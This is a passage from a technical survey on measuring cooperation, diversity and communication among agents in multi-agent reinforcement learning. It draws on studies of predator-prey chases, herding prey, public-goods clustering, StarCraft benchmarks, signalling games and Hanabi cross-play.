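Bettini and colleagues give the example of a rowboat with two agents on each side. Each agent applies a force between $-1$ and $+1$, and to turn the boat quickly, the two sides must push at full force in opposite directions. The ideal distance is therefore 2 between agents on opposite sides and 0 between agents on the same side. Four of the six pairs of agents are on opposite sides, so the ideal SND is $(4 \times 2 + 2 \times 0)/6 \approx 1.33$.

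Some teams had to keep a fixed SND during training. Those held at 1.33 steered best and learned faster than teams free to find their own level. Teams held at 0.5 did worse, but so did teams held at 2, so more difference between agents can be harmful.

Unlike some older measures, SND falls when agents duplicate each other's behaviour. In a navigation task with two goals, it was 1.49 for two agents with a goal each and 0.81 for eight agents with four per goal. A low value can therefore indicate redundant agents, but SND doesn't measure whether the extra agents are useful spares or a waste.

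Teams with the same reward sometimes had very different SND values. Four agents learned to collect the same reward whether they had four separate goals, three, two or a single shared one, but their SND fell almost to 0 as more of them shared a goal. The experimenters imposed this difference by assigning the goals.

In a flocking experiment, two robots earned the same reward in calm air before and after learning to fly in a headwind, so the reward did not show what they had learned. They had to travel north together, and one could shelter the other from the wind. For the first 100 rounds of training there was no wind, and the robots flew side by side with a low SND. A headwind then started, and over the next 300 rounds they learned to fly one behind the other. When the wind stopped, the reward returned to its earlier level, but SND stayed higher because the robots kept the sheltering formation.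 When the wind came back 200 rounds later, they earned the full reward at once.

Even here, SND alone would have shown only that the robots' policies differed, and seeing that the difference was useful also required looking at the formation and the wind.

### Which pairs count, and when difference pays

SND gives equal weight to every pair of agents, including pairs that never meet. *Graph-SND* (Ray, 2026) lets the investigator choose which pairs to compare, for example only agents that are close together or exchange messages. The result can be 0 even if the team contains very different agents, as long as the two agents in each chosen pair do not differ. If the aim is to save time, comparing a random tenth of the pairs works well. In a team of 100 agents, which has 4,950 pairs, the sampled value followed the full one throughout training with about a tenth of the computation.

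None of these measures shows whether a task rewards difference in the first place. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, approach this by comparing the best reward a team can earn when its members may differ with the best it can earn when they must all act alike:

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{het}} - R_{\text{hom}}.$$

Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, and the team's reward is the average of the two task scores. If a task's score is the largest effort any agent puts into it, two specialists earn $(1 + 1)/2 = 1$. Two agents that must divide their effort in the same way earn $1/2$ however they divide it, so $\Delta R = 1/2$. If a task's score is the average effort instead, both teams earn $1/2$, so specialising gains nothing.

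Amir and colleagues prove more generally that differences between agents can improve a team's score when the task rewards concentrating effort in a few agents, but not when it rewards spreading effort evenly. Trained teams in simulated games of tag and football followed the same pattern. But the advantage disappeared when the agents could observe more of their surroundings, because agents with identical networks could then use what they saw to take on different roles.

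## Predators, prey and moving groups: tracing group patterns to individual responses

A measure of diversity can't show whether one agent responds to another, because agents can act alike or differently while ignoring each other. A group moving through open space also has no handovers or cleaning actions to count. Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to measure the responses themselves in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They asked whether the predators that scored best in a chase were also working together.

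### Three slow predators and a fast prey

Three predators chased one prey around a walled, two-dimensional arena. The prey had a 25% higher top speed and 33% greater acceleration, so a single predator could hardly catch it. Whenever any predator touched the prey, all three received the same reward.

The researchers compared three kinds of predator. Chasers accelerated straight at the prey and ignored each other. Springs also headed for the prey, but simulated springs connected them, so each one's movement pulled on the others. The third kind learned with MADDPG, an algorithm that uses information about every agent's actions during training. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded ten long episodes for each kind.

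Chasers earned an average reward of 1.85, Springs 4.29 and the learned predators 13.70. The paper calls these figures log-scaled but describes the learned predators' lead as roughly tenfold, which fits unscaled rewards better. Because the prey is so fast, teamwork seems a natural explanation for that lead.

### Convergent cross mapping

To check, Barton and colleagues borrowed a method from ecology called convergent cross mapping, which Sugihara, May and colleagues (2012) introduced in *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems*. It assumes that if one thing influences another, a record of the second contains information about the first. Weather affects fish numbers, so a long record of fish numbers can help estimate past weather, but a record of the weather contains no information about the fish. To test whether predator 1 influences predator 2, an investigator therefore tries to estimate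 predator 1's movements from predator 2's.

Yuan and Shou (2022) set out the procedure in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*. Applied to two predators, it goes as follows:

1. Pick a moment $T$ and list predator 2's position then and at two earlier moments, $[y(T), y(T-\tau), y(T-2\tau)]$, where $\tau$ is a fixed gap.
2. Search the rest of the record for the moments $t_k$ when predator 2's recent positions were most similar.
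3. Look up predator 1's position at each of those moments and take a weighted average, $\hat{x}(T) = \sum_k w_k\, x(t_k)$, with the most weight on the closest matches.
4. Repeat for many moments and correlate the estimates with predator 1's real positions. This correlation is the cross-map skill.
5. Repeat everything with longer stretches of the record and see whether the skill rises.

Suppose the three best matches come from moments when predator 1 was 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 metres from the left wall, and their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The estimate is then $1.0 + 0.66 + 0.48 = 2.14$ metres.

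The method is called "convergent" because of its last step. A longer record contains closer matches, so the estimates should keep improving if the influence is real. If the two series merely resemble each other, the estimates may show some skill even with a short record, but that skill should soon stop rising as the record grows.

### A predator that moves like a pendulum

All three predators chase the same prey, so their paths would be related even if they ignored each other. Sugihara and colleagues showed in a simple fisheries model that cross mapping can tell a shared driver from a real interaction, but Barton and colleagues didn't rely on this. They ran a forced-action test like the one at the market stall. During testing, they made one predator follow the motion of a double pendulum, which is unrelated to the prey, and used cross mapping to measure whether its movements left traces in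 the other predators' paths.

The pendulum strongly influenced the Springs. Its influence on the Chasers was indistinguishable from zero, and its influence on the learned predators was at most slightly higher. The team with by far the highest reward therefore showed little sign that its members responded to each other, while the Springs, whose members clearly did, earned less than a third as much.

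The Springs show that the test can detect a strong connection, though perhaps not occasional help. The learned predators had also never met a partner that swung about and ignored the prey. They may have coordinated with a partner that hunted but ignored one that didn't. The prey apparently learned separately in each condition, so the three teams didn't face the same opponent. This is good evidence that high reward doesn't guarantee collaboration, but weaker evidence that these predators never collaborated.

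In a follow-up, *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*, Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018) proposed adding cross-map skill to the training objective. They expected maximising it to produce agents that oscillate in response to each other and ignore the task, so they suggested training towards a moderate level. They described the experiment but did not report running it.

### Where cross mapping goes wrong

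Cross mapping is least reliable when one agent follows another very closely. If predator 2 copies every move of predator 1, either path can be recovered from the other, so the influence seems to run both ways. Sugihara and colleagues warned that investigators must rule out such synchrony first. This is difficult when studying teams, because tight coordination often looks like synchrony.

Shared rhythms can also make a test detect influence where none exists. Cobey and Baskerville (2016), in *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease*, simulated two strains of a disease with the same seasonal cycle. The original test, which checks whether predictive skill rises with more data, always found an influence in one direction, even when neither strain affected the other. Two predators circling an arena at the same pace might cause the same error.

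Ye, Deyle and colleagues (2015), in *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping*, added a check on timing. A cause comes before its effect, so if predator 1 influences predator 2, predator 2's path should reveal where predator 1 was a moment ago better than where it will be next. Cobey and Baskerville found that this check gave fewer false alarms but missed some weak influences. It was also unreliable when the system was changing. When they let one transmission rate drift during the record, the test missed the real influence in 29 of 100 simulations and detected a non-existent one in 44. Agents that are still learning drift in a similar way, so an investigator should stop the learning before recording, as Barton and colleagues did.

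Random noise is a further difficulty because the theory assumes a system that follows fixed rules. In one of Yuan and Shou's simulations, two species moved in step and the method failed. Adding noise broke up the synchrony but violated the fixed-rules assumption, so the method still did badly. The method can give odd results even in simple physical systems. McCracken and Weigel (2014) report in *Convergent Cross-Mapping and Pairwise Asymmetric Inference* that in a basic electrical circuit, the method identifies either the voltage or the current as the driver, depending on the frequency of the source.

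Ecologists accept these problems because they often can't experiment on a whole fishery. Researchers can give a trained policy any observation and see which action it chooses, so they have less need to infer its responses from recorded paths.

### Herds that nobody rewarded

*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, by Mi, Li and colleagues, traces group patterns in simulated prey to individual responses. It builds on *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, in which Li, Li and Zhao (2023) found that prey trained only to avoid capture formed flocks and swirls.

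In the newer work, a prey loses one point when a predator touches it, and the predator gains one. Prey also receive small penalties for accelerating and turning and, in a walled arena, lose a tenth of a point for touching a wall. No part of the reward depends on staying near other prey. Each prey observes its own position and movement, and the relative positions and headings of up to six predators and six other prey. It controls how sharply it turns and how hard it accelerates.

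The prey still formed groups. In an open arena, where an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the other, they herded when predators were present, lining up and drawing closer together. Without predators, they only lined up. In a walled square, they swirled around.

### Which observations the prey need

To trace these patterns to individual decisions, Mi and colleagues began with SHAP, a method that applies Shapley values to a network's inputs. The inputs take the place of team members, and the network's output takes the place of the team score. For a prey's turning rate $f(o)$ after observation $o$,

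$$f(o) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average output over a set of background observations and $\phi_i$ is the credit for input $i$. If a prey usually turns at a rate of 0 but now turns at 0.8, the nearest predator's position might receive 0.6 of that and a neighbour's position 0.2.

Mi and colleagues applied this to records of 50 prey over 500 steps. The position of the nearest predator had the largest effect on turning. Acceleration depended very little on any input, and prey forced to accelerate at full power still formed compact groups.

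The attributions were also flawed because they gave different amounts of credit to the horizontal and vertical parts of the predator's position, even though the open arena has no preferred direction. Mi and colleagues explain this partly by the recorded data, which may have favoured some directions.

They therefore retrained the prey without certain inputs. Prey that couldn't observe their neighbours' headings still lined up and grouped, but prey without relative positions showed no collective behaviour. The neighbours' headings therefore aren't necessary, but the original prey may still have used them, since a retrained network can learn to manage with other cues, as Grupen's cooks did when they could no longer see which way a teammate was facing.

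The finding about positions also doesn't establish that the prey respond to each other. Mi and colleagues describe the removed inputs only as relative positions, which could include those of both predators and other prey. If predator positions were removed, the prey would have had difficulty fleeing. A test of whether prey respond to each other would have to hide only the positions of other prey.

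### The agent response map

Mi and colleagues next examined how these individual responses produce a herd. They froze the scene at one moment and placed a virtual prey somewhere in the arena. They worked out what it would observe there, fed that to the trained network and recorded the turning rate. Repeating this across the arena gives what they call an agent response map, which shows what the policy would do at every position. The real agents can't see the virtual prey, so it doesn't disturb them.

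The map had sharp edges along the predators' Voronoi boundary, where the two nearest predators are equally far away. Prey on opposite sides of the boundary turned in different directions. When real prey started out scattered, they gathered on the boundary and moved along it. The prey followed the boundary to its new position when the predators moved.

Mi and colleagues checked the map in two ways. They measured how abruptly the turning rate changed from place to place, which was about 40 at the boundary and below 5 elsewhere. They also tracked the trained prey, which settled about 0.05 from the boundary in the simulation's units, while prey in three well-known rule-based flocking models settled about 0.10 away. After a sudden push, the trained prey stayed within 0.15 of the boundary, and the rule-based prey strayed further. When the predators moved and then stopped, the trained prey returned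 to the boundary within 30 seconds, but they strayed further and took longer to return when the predators moved at twice the prey's speed.

The sharpness of the edges is weak evidence that the prey learned the geometry. Each prey receives a list of predators ordered by distance, so a different predator becomes first in the list at the Voronoi boundary. Almost any policy that turns according to the nearest predator would have an edge there, even one that ran towards that predator. The distances are better evidence because they come from real prey, but they were compared with rule-based models designed to imitate flocks, not to stay between predators. A simple rule of fleeing from the nearest predator would have been a stricter test.

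The researchers used a similar map for a cooperative task in which robots had to fill a star or a letter B. Each robot earned a reward when it was inside the shape, not colliding, and well placed relative to its neighbours and the nearby empty cells. This time the map showed the critic's value, which is the training algorithm's estimate of future reward at each position. At first the value was highest in the empty middle of the shape, but the peak moved to the edges as robots filled the middle. The same shift occurred for the letter B when the robots' observations were noisy.

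In this task, what one robot does changes where the next one should go, much as in Team C at the market stall. But the critic's map shows where the robots stood to gain, not where they would go, because the critic doesn't choose their actions. To see where they would go, one would have to map the action network. The high value of empty space inside the shape also follows fairly directly from the reward.

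### Avoiding predators together

The response map seems to do more than redescribe the herd, even though the prey gather on a line and the map has a line in the same place. The map comes from individual responses at one frozen moment, and its prediction of where prey will go next could have turned out wrong.

It also suggests a simple mechanism. If two stationary predators are ten metres apart, a prey three metres from the left one runs right until it is five metres from both, where another step would bring it closer to the right one. Every prey between them that follows the same rule ends up on the same line, so the prey gather even though each responds only to the predators.

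This mechanism explains why the prey gather on the boundary, but not why they all face the same way along it or why they line up when there are no predators. Mi and colleagues fill the inputs for missing predators with zeros, which is apparently also what a prey would observe if a predator were exactly where it stood. Prey that seem to flock calmly may therefore be reacting as if a predator were present. In the walled arena, they deliberately set the predator's relative position to zero for every prey, which removed any clue to its direction, and the prey still swirled steadily. The prey's expected reward was lower near the walls, so the swirl seems to be a way of moving without hitting anything.

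The herd is cooperative only if the prey help each other survive. Each one is trained on its own losses, and fleeing the nearest predator is enough to bring them together. Li, Li and Zhao observed that groups confused predators, which could protect every member. But they also observed predators picking off prey at the edges, so the prey in the middle may be safer only because others are more exposed. Comparing how often prey are caught alone and in groups of different sizes would help settle this. For now, individual avoidance explains most of the grouping, and there is little evidence of mutual help.

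### Clusters around a shared resource

Researchers can test such an explanation more directly by removing the proposed response and checking whether the group pattern disappears. Zhang and Zhao (2026) did this in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*. They placed 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators here always produce a resource, to their own disadvantage, while defectors only consume it. The agents learn when to stay put, move left or move right, and each sees only its own patch and the two next to it.

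On a patch with $\varphi$ units of resource and $n$ agents, a cooperator earns $7\varphi - 1 - n/20$ per unit of time and a defector earns $6\varphi - n/20$. When the agents are spread evenly, $\varphi$ is about 0.70 and $n$ is 10, so a cooperator earns about 3.4 and a defector about 3.7.

Zhang and Zhao measured the clustering of cooperators by dividing the variance in their number per patch by the mean. This ratio is about 1 when cooperators are scattered at random, and it rose to 24.7 when only the cooperators learned and the defectors moved at random. On poor patches with one richer neighbour, cooperators moved towards the richer patch 71% of the time and away from it 8% of the time.

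The researchers replaced each agent's learned table with a short rule that kept this preference, and the clusters formed again. When they made moves towards and away from richer patches equally likely, clustering fell back to about 1 in every test run. This test is stronger evidence than a map because it shows that, at least under the simplified rules, the clusters depend on the preference.

Clustering lowered total welfare from 2,199 under random movement to 1,759. Total production didn't depend on where the cooperators stood, so gathering raised the total benefit by only 68, from 2,998 to 3,066, while losses from crowding rose by 506. When both types learned and training penalized each agent for the crowding it imposed on others, the clusters almost vanished and welfare returned to about the level of random movement.

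When cooperators learned four times as fast as defectors, the clusters travelled round the ring as bands. In travelling runs, about 96% of the cooperators moved more often in the band's direction than against it, and they kept this preference even when both neighbouring patches looked the same. Zhang and Zhao then averaged each agent's policy with its mirror image, which removed any preference for left or right. In one condition, this stopped the bands in 48 of 50 test runs, while clustering fell only slightly, from 22.6 to 20.9. So hundreds of agents can move in the same direction because they learned the same directional preference in training. Mi and colleagues' prey also observe their own heading, so a shared learned preference might help to explain why they line up without seeing which way their neighbours face.

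### Mixing agents from separate training runs

When both types learned at the same rate, clustering was only 7.9, compared with 24.7 when the cooperators learned alone. Perhaps the cooperators had learned a weaker preference, or the trained defectors were breaking up the clusters during the test. To tell these explanations apart, Zhang and Zhao stopped all learning and combined cooperators from one training run with defectors from another, a method similar to cross-play.

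| Cooperators trained with | Defectors in the test | Clustering | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| random defectors | random | 24.7 | 1,759 |
| random defectors | trained | 45.6 | 883 |
| learning defectors | random | 11.0 | 2,022 |
| learning defectors | trained | 7.9 | 1,977 |

Cooperators that had trained with learning defectors clustered much less than those that hadn't, even when the defectors in the test moved at random, so training had changed the cooperators. The same trained defectors also had opposite effects on the two kinds of cooperator, which a test with only one kind would have missed. They reduced clustering from 11.0 to 7.9 among cooperators that had trained with them and raised it from 24.7 to 45.6 among those that hadn't. Each effect went in the same direction in all ten training seeds.

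The mixed teams put agents in situations they hadn't trained for, so the 45.6 figure doesn't describe how either population behaves with its usual partners. The comparison also applies only to policies trained for 200 episodes. In a few longer runs, clustering eventually reached 20.3 when both types learned, compared with 24.9 when cooperators learned alone, so most of the difference disappeared.

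It is tempting to ask how much of the fall from 24.7 to 7.9 is due to each population, but Zhang and Zhao decline to divide it into shares because the effects don't add up independently. The answer depends on which population one changes first:

- Changing the cooperators first lowers clustering by 13.7, and changing the defectors then lowers it by 3.1. The cooperators' share of the fall is 82% and the defectors' is 18%.
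- Changing the defectors first raises clustering by 20.9, and changing the cooperators then lowers it by 37.7. The cooperators' share is now 224% and the defectors' is −124%.

A Shapley value would average the two orders and assign the defectors a rise of 8.9 in clustering, although they lower clustering among the cooperators they trained with. Here the interaction index from the parcel example is $7.9 - 11.0 - 45.6 + 24.7 = -24.0$, which is larger in magnitude than the total fall of 16.8 that the Shapley values would divide.

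## StarCraft, signalling games and Hanabi: do agents use what teammates do and say?

Zhang and Zhao found out what their agents had learned by changing the agents around them. A blunter test is to hide the other agents and check whether the team still succeeds. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) did this with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a popular set of small battles that many methods now win almost every time.

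### Winning battles almost blind

In SMAC, each agent controls one unit, and the team fights an army run by the game's built-in AI. Good play looks cooperative, with tactics such as concentrating fire on one enemy at a time or retreating so that slower enemies give chase. Agents normally observe the health and position of nearby allies and enemies, but Ellis and colleagues trained teams whose agents received little more than the time step and their own ID number.

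Such an agent can learn only a timetable, such as "at step 12, attack enemy 2". If a battle always starts the same way and every action has a predictable result, some timetable will do as well as any policy that uses observations. Team B's two robots covered the market stall this way, each following a clock and ignoring the other.

Ellis and colleagues used the algorithms MAPPO and QMIX, and plotted the win rates for each map without giving exact figures. The maps are named after their units, so 3s5z has three stalkers and five zealots on each side, and 8m_vs_9m has eight marines against nine.

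| How the time-only teams did | Maps |
|---|---|
| As well as teams that could see, with MAPPO | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| High win rates, but well below teams that could see | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| Well with QMIX, after MAPPO failed or fell short | 2c_vs_64zg, MMM2 |
| No good policy with either algorithm | 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor |

Both algorithms failed on only four of SMAC's 14 maps. The baneling battle that Singh and Rosman used to study spare agents is one of the maps that a team can win by following a set schedule of actions.

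SMAC gives each agent a list of the actions open to it, and an attack on an enemy appears on the list only when that enemy is within range. The time-only agents received this list too, so they could tell when an enemy had come close, and some of their success may be due to that. But the list contains almost nothing about teammates, so these teams won without their members observing what the others were doing.

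These agents may still have cooperated, since a timetable can have several of them fire at the same target, so that each shot helps the next one to kill. But the win rate doesn't show whether any agent responded to another. The experiment shows that agents can do well on many maps without using what they see, but not that ordinary agents actually ignore it.

The researchers examined ordinary agents by training a second network to reproduce a QMIX team's estimates of its future reward from the time step alone. On every map they tested except 5m_vs_6m, the typical error was below 12% of the average estimate. This is weaker evidence, because the remaining reward shrinks as a battle goes on, whatever the agents observe.

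### What the redesigned battles changed

SMACv2, the replacement benchmark, randomly draws each team's units from three types and varies their starting positions. It also gives units their true sight and attack ranges instead of using the same range for all. Because the units and positions change, a fixed timetable of actions should fail, and the time-only teams learned no good policy on any map. When the researchers fixed the starting positions again, ordinary MAPPO teams won nearly every battle, so the random starts account for much of the difficulty.

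*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) addressed the same weakness differently, by adding noise to the agents' observations and varying how episodes start.

Agents in SMACv2 have to use their observations, but not necessarily what they observe about teammates. In the five-unit battles, hiding everything about teammates raised the error in predicting QMIX's estimates of future reward by 4% to 5% of the average estimate, compared with about 6% to 7% for hiding everything about enemies. The estimates therefore depended on teammates, but this doesn't show that the agents' decisions did.

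A harder version of SMACv2 makes one agent's knowledge matter to the others. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it for the rest of the battle, but its teammates can't, even at close range. Hiding enemies had made little difference when agents were given a list of available actions, so the researchers removed the list. Without it, MAPPO and QMIX teams struggled to reach even modest win rates, although they came close to solving some maps when every agent could see the enemies. The agents had apparently not learned to infer an enemy's location from a teammate's behaviour.

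### Do benchmarks require memory and coordination?

In February 2026 Tessera and colleagues published a broader check. The Dec-POMDP model assumes that agents have to remember what they saw and coordinate without seeing everything. The researchers tested whether 37 popular scenarios really lead agents to do this. They trained IPPO and MAPPO teams with and without memory, ten times each, and applied four main tests:

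- Memory: agents with memory score higher, and their actions depend on their past as well as on what they currently observe.
- Private information: one agent's history and current observation help to predict another's action.
- Simultaneous actions: two agents' actions depend on each other in ways their current observations don't explain.
- Influence over time: one agent's past helps to predict another's next action, beyond what the second agent's own past predicts.

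| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory | Private information | Simultaneous actions | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE, simple moving particles | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, imitating the SMAC maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, imitating SMACv2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax, jointed robots | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, original | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
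| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

In all 37 scenarios the agents' actions depended on their past, but memory raised the score in only 16. This is the most solid finding because it rests on a direct comparison of scores. Memory helped on every imitation SMAC map. This can fit with the success of the timetables, since a network with memory can count time steps and could be using its memory to follow a timetable.

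The other three tests are easy to pass. The researchers shuffled each agent's actions within an episode and counted a measure as present if its original value exceeded the shuffled average. With no real dependence, that would happen by chance roughly half the time. A scenario also passed if any agent passed under any training method. The totals are therefore better read as upper limits.

The private-information test has a more basic problem. It estimates

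$$\text{PIF}_{i \to j} = I(\tau^i_{t-1}, o^i_t;\; a^j_t \mid \tau^j_{t-1}, o^j_t),$$

where $\tau^i_{t-1}$ is everything agent $i$ has observed and done before step $t$, $o^i_t$ is what it observes now, and $a^j_t$ is agent $j$'s action. But agent $j$ chooses its action from $\tau^j_{t-1}$ and $o^j_t$ alone. Once an investigator knows both, agent $i$'s records can't improve the prediction, unless the agents share a source of randomness. In Team C, robot 2 takes the left side because it saw robot 1 on the right, and a diary kept by robot 1 would add nothing. The true value is therefore 0 even for a team that cooperates closely. The positive results presumably reflect the difficulty of estimating this quantity from limited data. The estimates did separate the original Overcooked from V2, which deliberately hides more from each cook, so they may track something related to hidden information.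 They don't show that 26 teams used it.

The influence test avoids this problem because it leaves out what agent $j$ observes now, but a shared cause can still look like influence. If one soldier sees an enemy approaching and the next soldier sees it a moment later, the first soldier's record predicts the second's retreat, even if neither looks at the other.

The MPE scenario with the highest influence has a speaker and a listener. The speaker knows which landmark is the target but can't move, while the listener can move but has to learn the target from the speaker's messages. If the listener reliably reaches the target, it must be using the messages. This doesn't follow when the listener can find out what to do another way.

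### Messages that carry information and messages that change behaviour

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) studied such a case in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* and distinguished two things that people tend to group together as communication.

*Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. One way to measure it is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

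$$SC = I(m; a).$$

*Positive listening* means that at least one message changes what the receiver does. If $\pi(o, m)$ is the receiver's policy when it observes $o$ and receives $m$, and $\mathbf{0}$ stands for a blank message, then positive listening requires

$$\lVert \pi(o, m) - \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) \rVert > 0$$

for some $m$, where the bars stand for the distance between the resulting courses of behaviour.

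To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the *causal influence of communication*. The experimenter freezes a situation, tries every possible message in it and records how the probabilities of the receiver's actions change:

$$C(o) = \sum_m \sum_a p(m)\,\pi(a \mid o, m) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid o, m)}{\sum_{m'} p(m')\,\pi(a \mid o, m')}.$$

The weight $p(m)$ is the probability given to each message. The fraction compares what the receiver does after one message with what it does on average over all messages. If the message makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The final figure is the average of $C(o)$ over many situations. It is a forced-action test applied to messages. Jaques and colleagues measured the influence of agents' actions on other agents in a similar way, and also used that influence as an extra training reward.

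### A lamp that nobody watches

Suppose two robots have to lift a crate that is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right door. The team scores 1 if both go to the correct door. Robot 1 sees the crate, shows a red lamp for left or a green one for right, and goes to that door. Robot 2 can see the crate through a window and goes to the correct door without ever looking at the lamp.

Red occurs with left in half the rounds and green with right in the other half, so speaker consistency is 1 bit, by the same calculation as for Team B. The mutual information between the lamp and robot 2's door is also 1 bit, because both depend on the crate.

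Now freeze a round with the crate on the left, and force the lamp to be red and then green, with equal weight. Robot 2 goes left both times, so

$$C = \tfrac12 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{1} + \tfrac12 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{1} = 0 \text{ bits}.$$

Suppose instead that somebody has bricked up the window and robot 2 has learned to follow the lamp. The score is still 1. In the frozen round, robot 2 now goes left after red and right after green, so it takes each door half the time on average:

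$$C = \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1}{1/2} + \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1}{1/2} = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

| | Score | Lamp and robot 1's door | Lamp and robot 2's door | Causal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window open | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Window bricked up | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The equal weights affect the result. Lowe and colleagues' procedure instead weights each message by how often the sender would send it in that situation. Robot 1 always shows red when the crate is on the left, so green would have no weight and the influence would be 0, even with the window bricked up.

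Correlating messages with the receiver's actions can also miss listening. In an example from Lowe and colleagues, one agent always announces its move truthfully and the other picks the best reply to it. The payoffs change at random every round, so the best reply to "I'll choose 1" is sometimes 1 and sometimes 2. Over many rounds the announcements and replies look unrelated, even though the second agent used every announcement.

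### Trained agents that signal to nobody

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games with random payoffs. In each round, both agents saw new payoff tables for themselves and their partner, exchanged messages and then chose an action. Each agent earned its own reward, and their interests only partly overlapped, so the pairs weren't strictly teams.

The agents seemed to communicate by several measures, and their messages predicted their next actions much better than random messages would have. But almost nothing changed when the researchers trained new pairs and replaced every message with a random one before it arrived.

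| Actions per agent | Reward, real messages | Reward, scrambled | Speaker consistency, real | Speaker consistency, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.60 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The messages in the scrambled version could not have helped the receiver, yet they were about as informative as the real ones. The causal-influence results are consistent with this. The lowest possible value on the published scale is the natural logarithm of the number of possible messages, whereas mutual information would start from 0. The average was 0.022 above that minimum with two actions per agent and indistinguishable from the minimum with eight.

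The messages were informative because the networks used the same layers to choose both actions and messages. Those layers learned to sort situations by the best action, so even an untrained message output tended to follow the same sorting. With a separate network for messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.03, 0.12 and 0.02.

Like robot 2 with its window, the receivers had little reason to use the messages, because the payoff tables already showed what the other agent was likely to do. Lowe and colleagues trained small networks to predict that action, and removing the message hardly reduced their accuracy.

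Lowe and colleagues advise against testing whether agents use messages by removing them after training and seeing whether the reward falls. A network may fail because it never received a blank input during training, even if the messages were worthless. They recommend training one set of agents with messages and another without. Later work has kept the distinction between signalling and listening. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also warns that a receiver may ignore a message however informative it is.

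### Hanabi and partners from other training runs

Players of the card game Hanabi can't realistically ignore their partners, because they hold their cards facing outwards and see every hand except their own. The team builds five stacks, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or spends a shared token on a hint that identifies all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank. A perfect game scores 25. Three wrong plays end the game, and the team then gets 0 under the strict scoring described in *The Convention Gap* (2026).

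Researchers usually train Hanabi agents by self-play, where an agent's partners are copies of itself. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested such agents with unfamiliar partners. They trained twelve agents in separate runs using the Simplified Action Decoder, a strong method at the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners but 2.52 with agents from other runs.

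The second figure is the cross-play score. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define it for a two-player game as

$$XP = \frac{J_{12} + J_{21}}{2},$$

where $J_{12}$ is the expected team score when the first player comes from run 1 and the second from run 2, and $J_{21}$ is the expected score when they swap seats. The gap between self-play and cross-play here is $23.97 - 2.52 = 21.45$ points.

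The gap arises because a hint can carry more than its literal meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of two agents that train together and might come to use "these cards are blue" to mean "play your leftmost card". The choice of colour is arbitrary, so agents from another training run may use red instead. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took that as "play your second card".

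Hu and colleagues use a game with ten levers to illustrate the problem. Two strangers each pull a lever and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1. But a stranger trained separately could have settled on any of the nine, so the expected reward with a stranger is only $1/9 \approx 0.11$. Two strangers would do better if both pulled the tenth lever, which stands out because its reward is different.

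Their remedy, Other-Play, trains each agent with a partner whose labels are scrambled:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)).$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, $J$ is the expected team score, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping blue and red throughout. A code that depends on blue no longer works, because the partner may see blue as red. The cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their own cards they could play. Some private codes survived. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

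### Cross-play since 2020

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) nearly closed the gap between training runs in two-player Hanabi by changing one setting in an ordinary algorithm, IPPO. They increased the small bonus that training normally includes for keeping an agent's choices varied. With a bonus weight of 0.01, the agents scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a weight of 0.05, the agents scored 24.48 and 24.45. The likely reason is that an arbitrary code helps only if both agents follow it reliably, and a larger bonus keeps them too unpredictable early in training for one to take hold.

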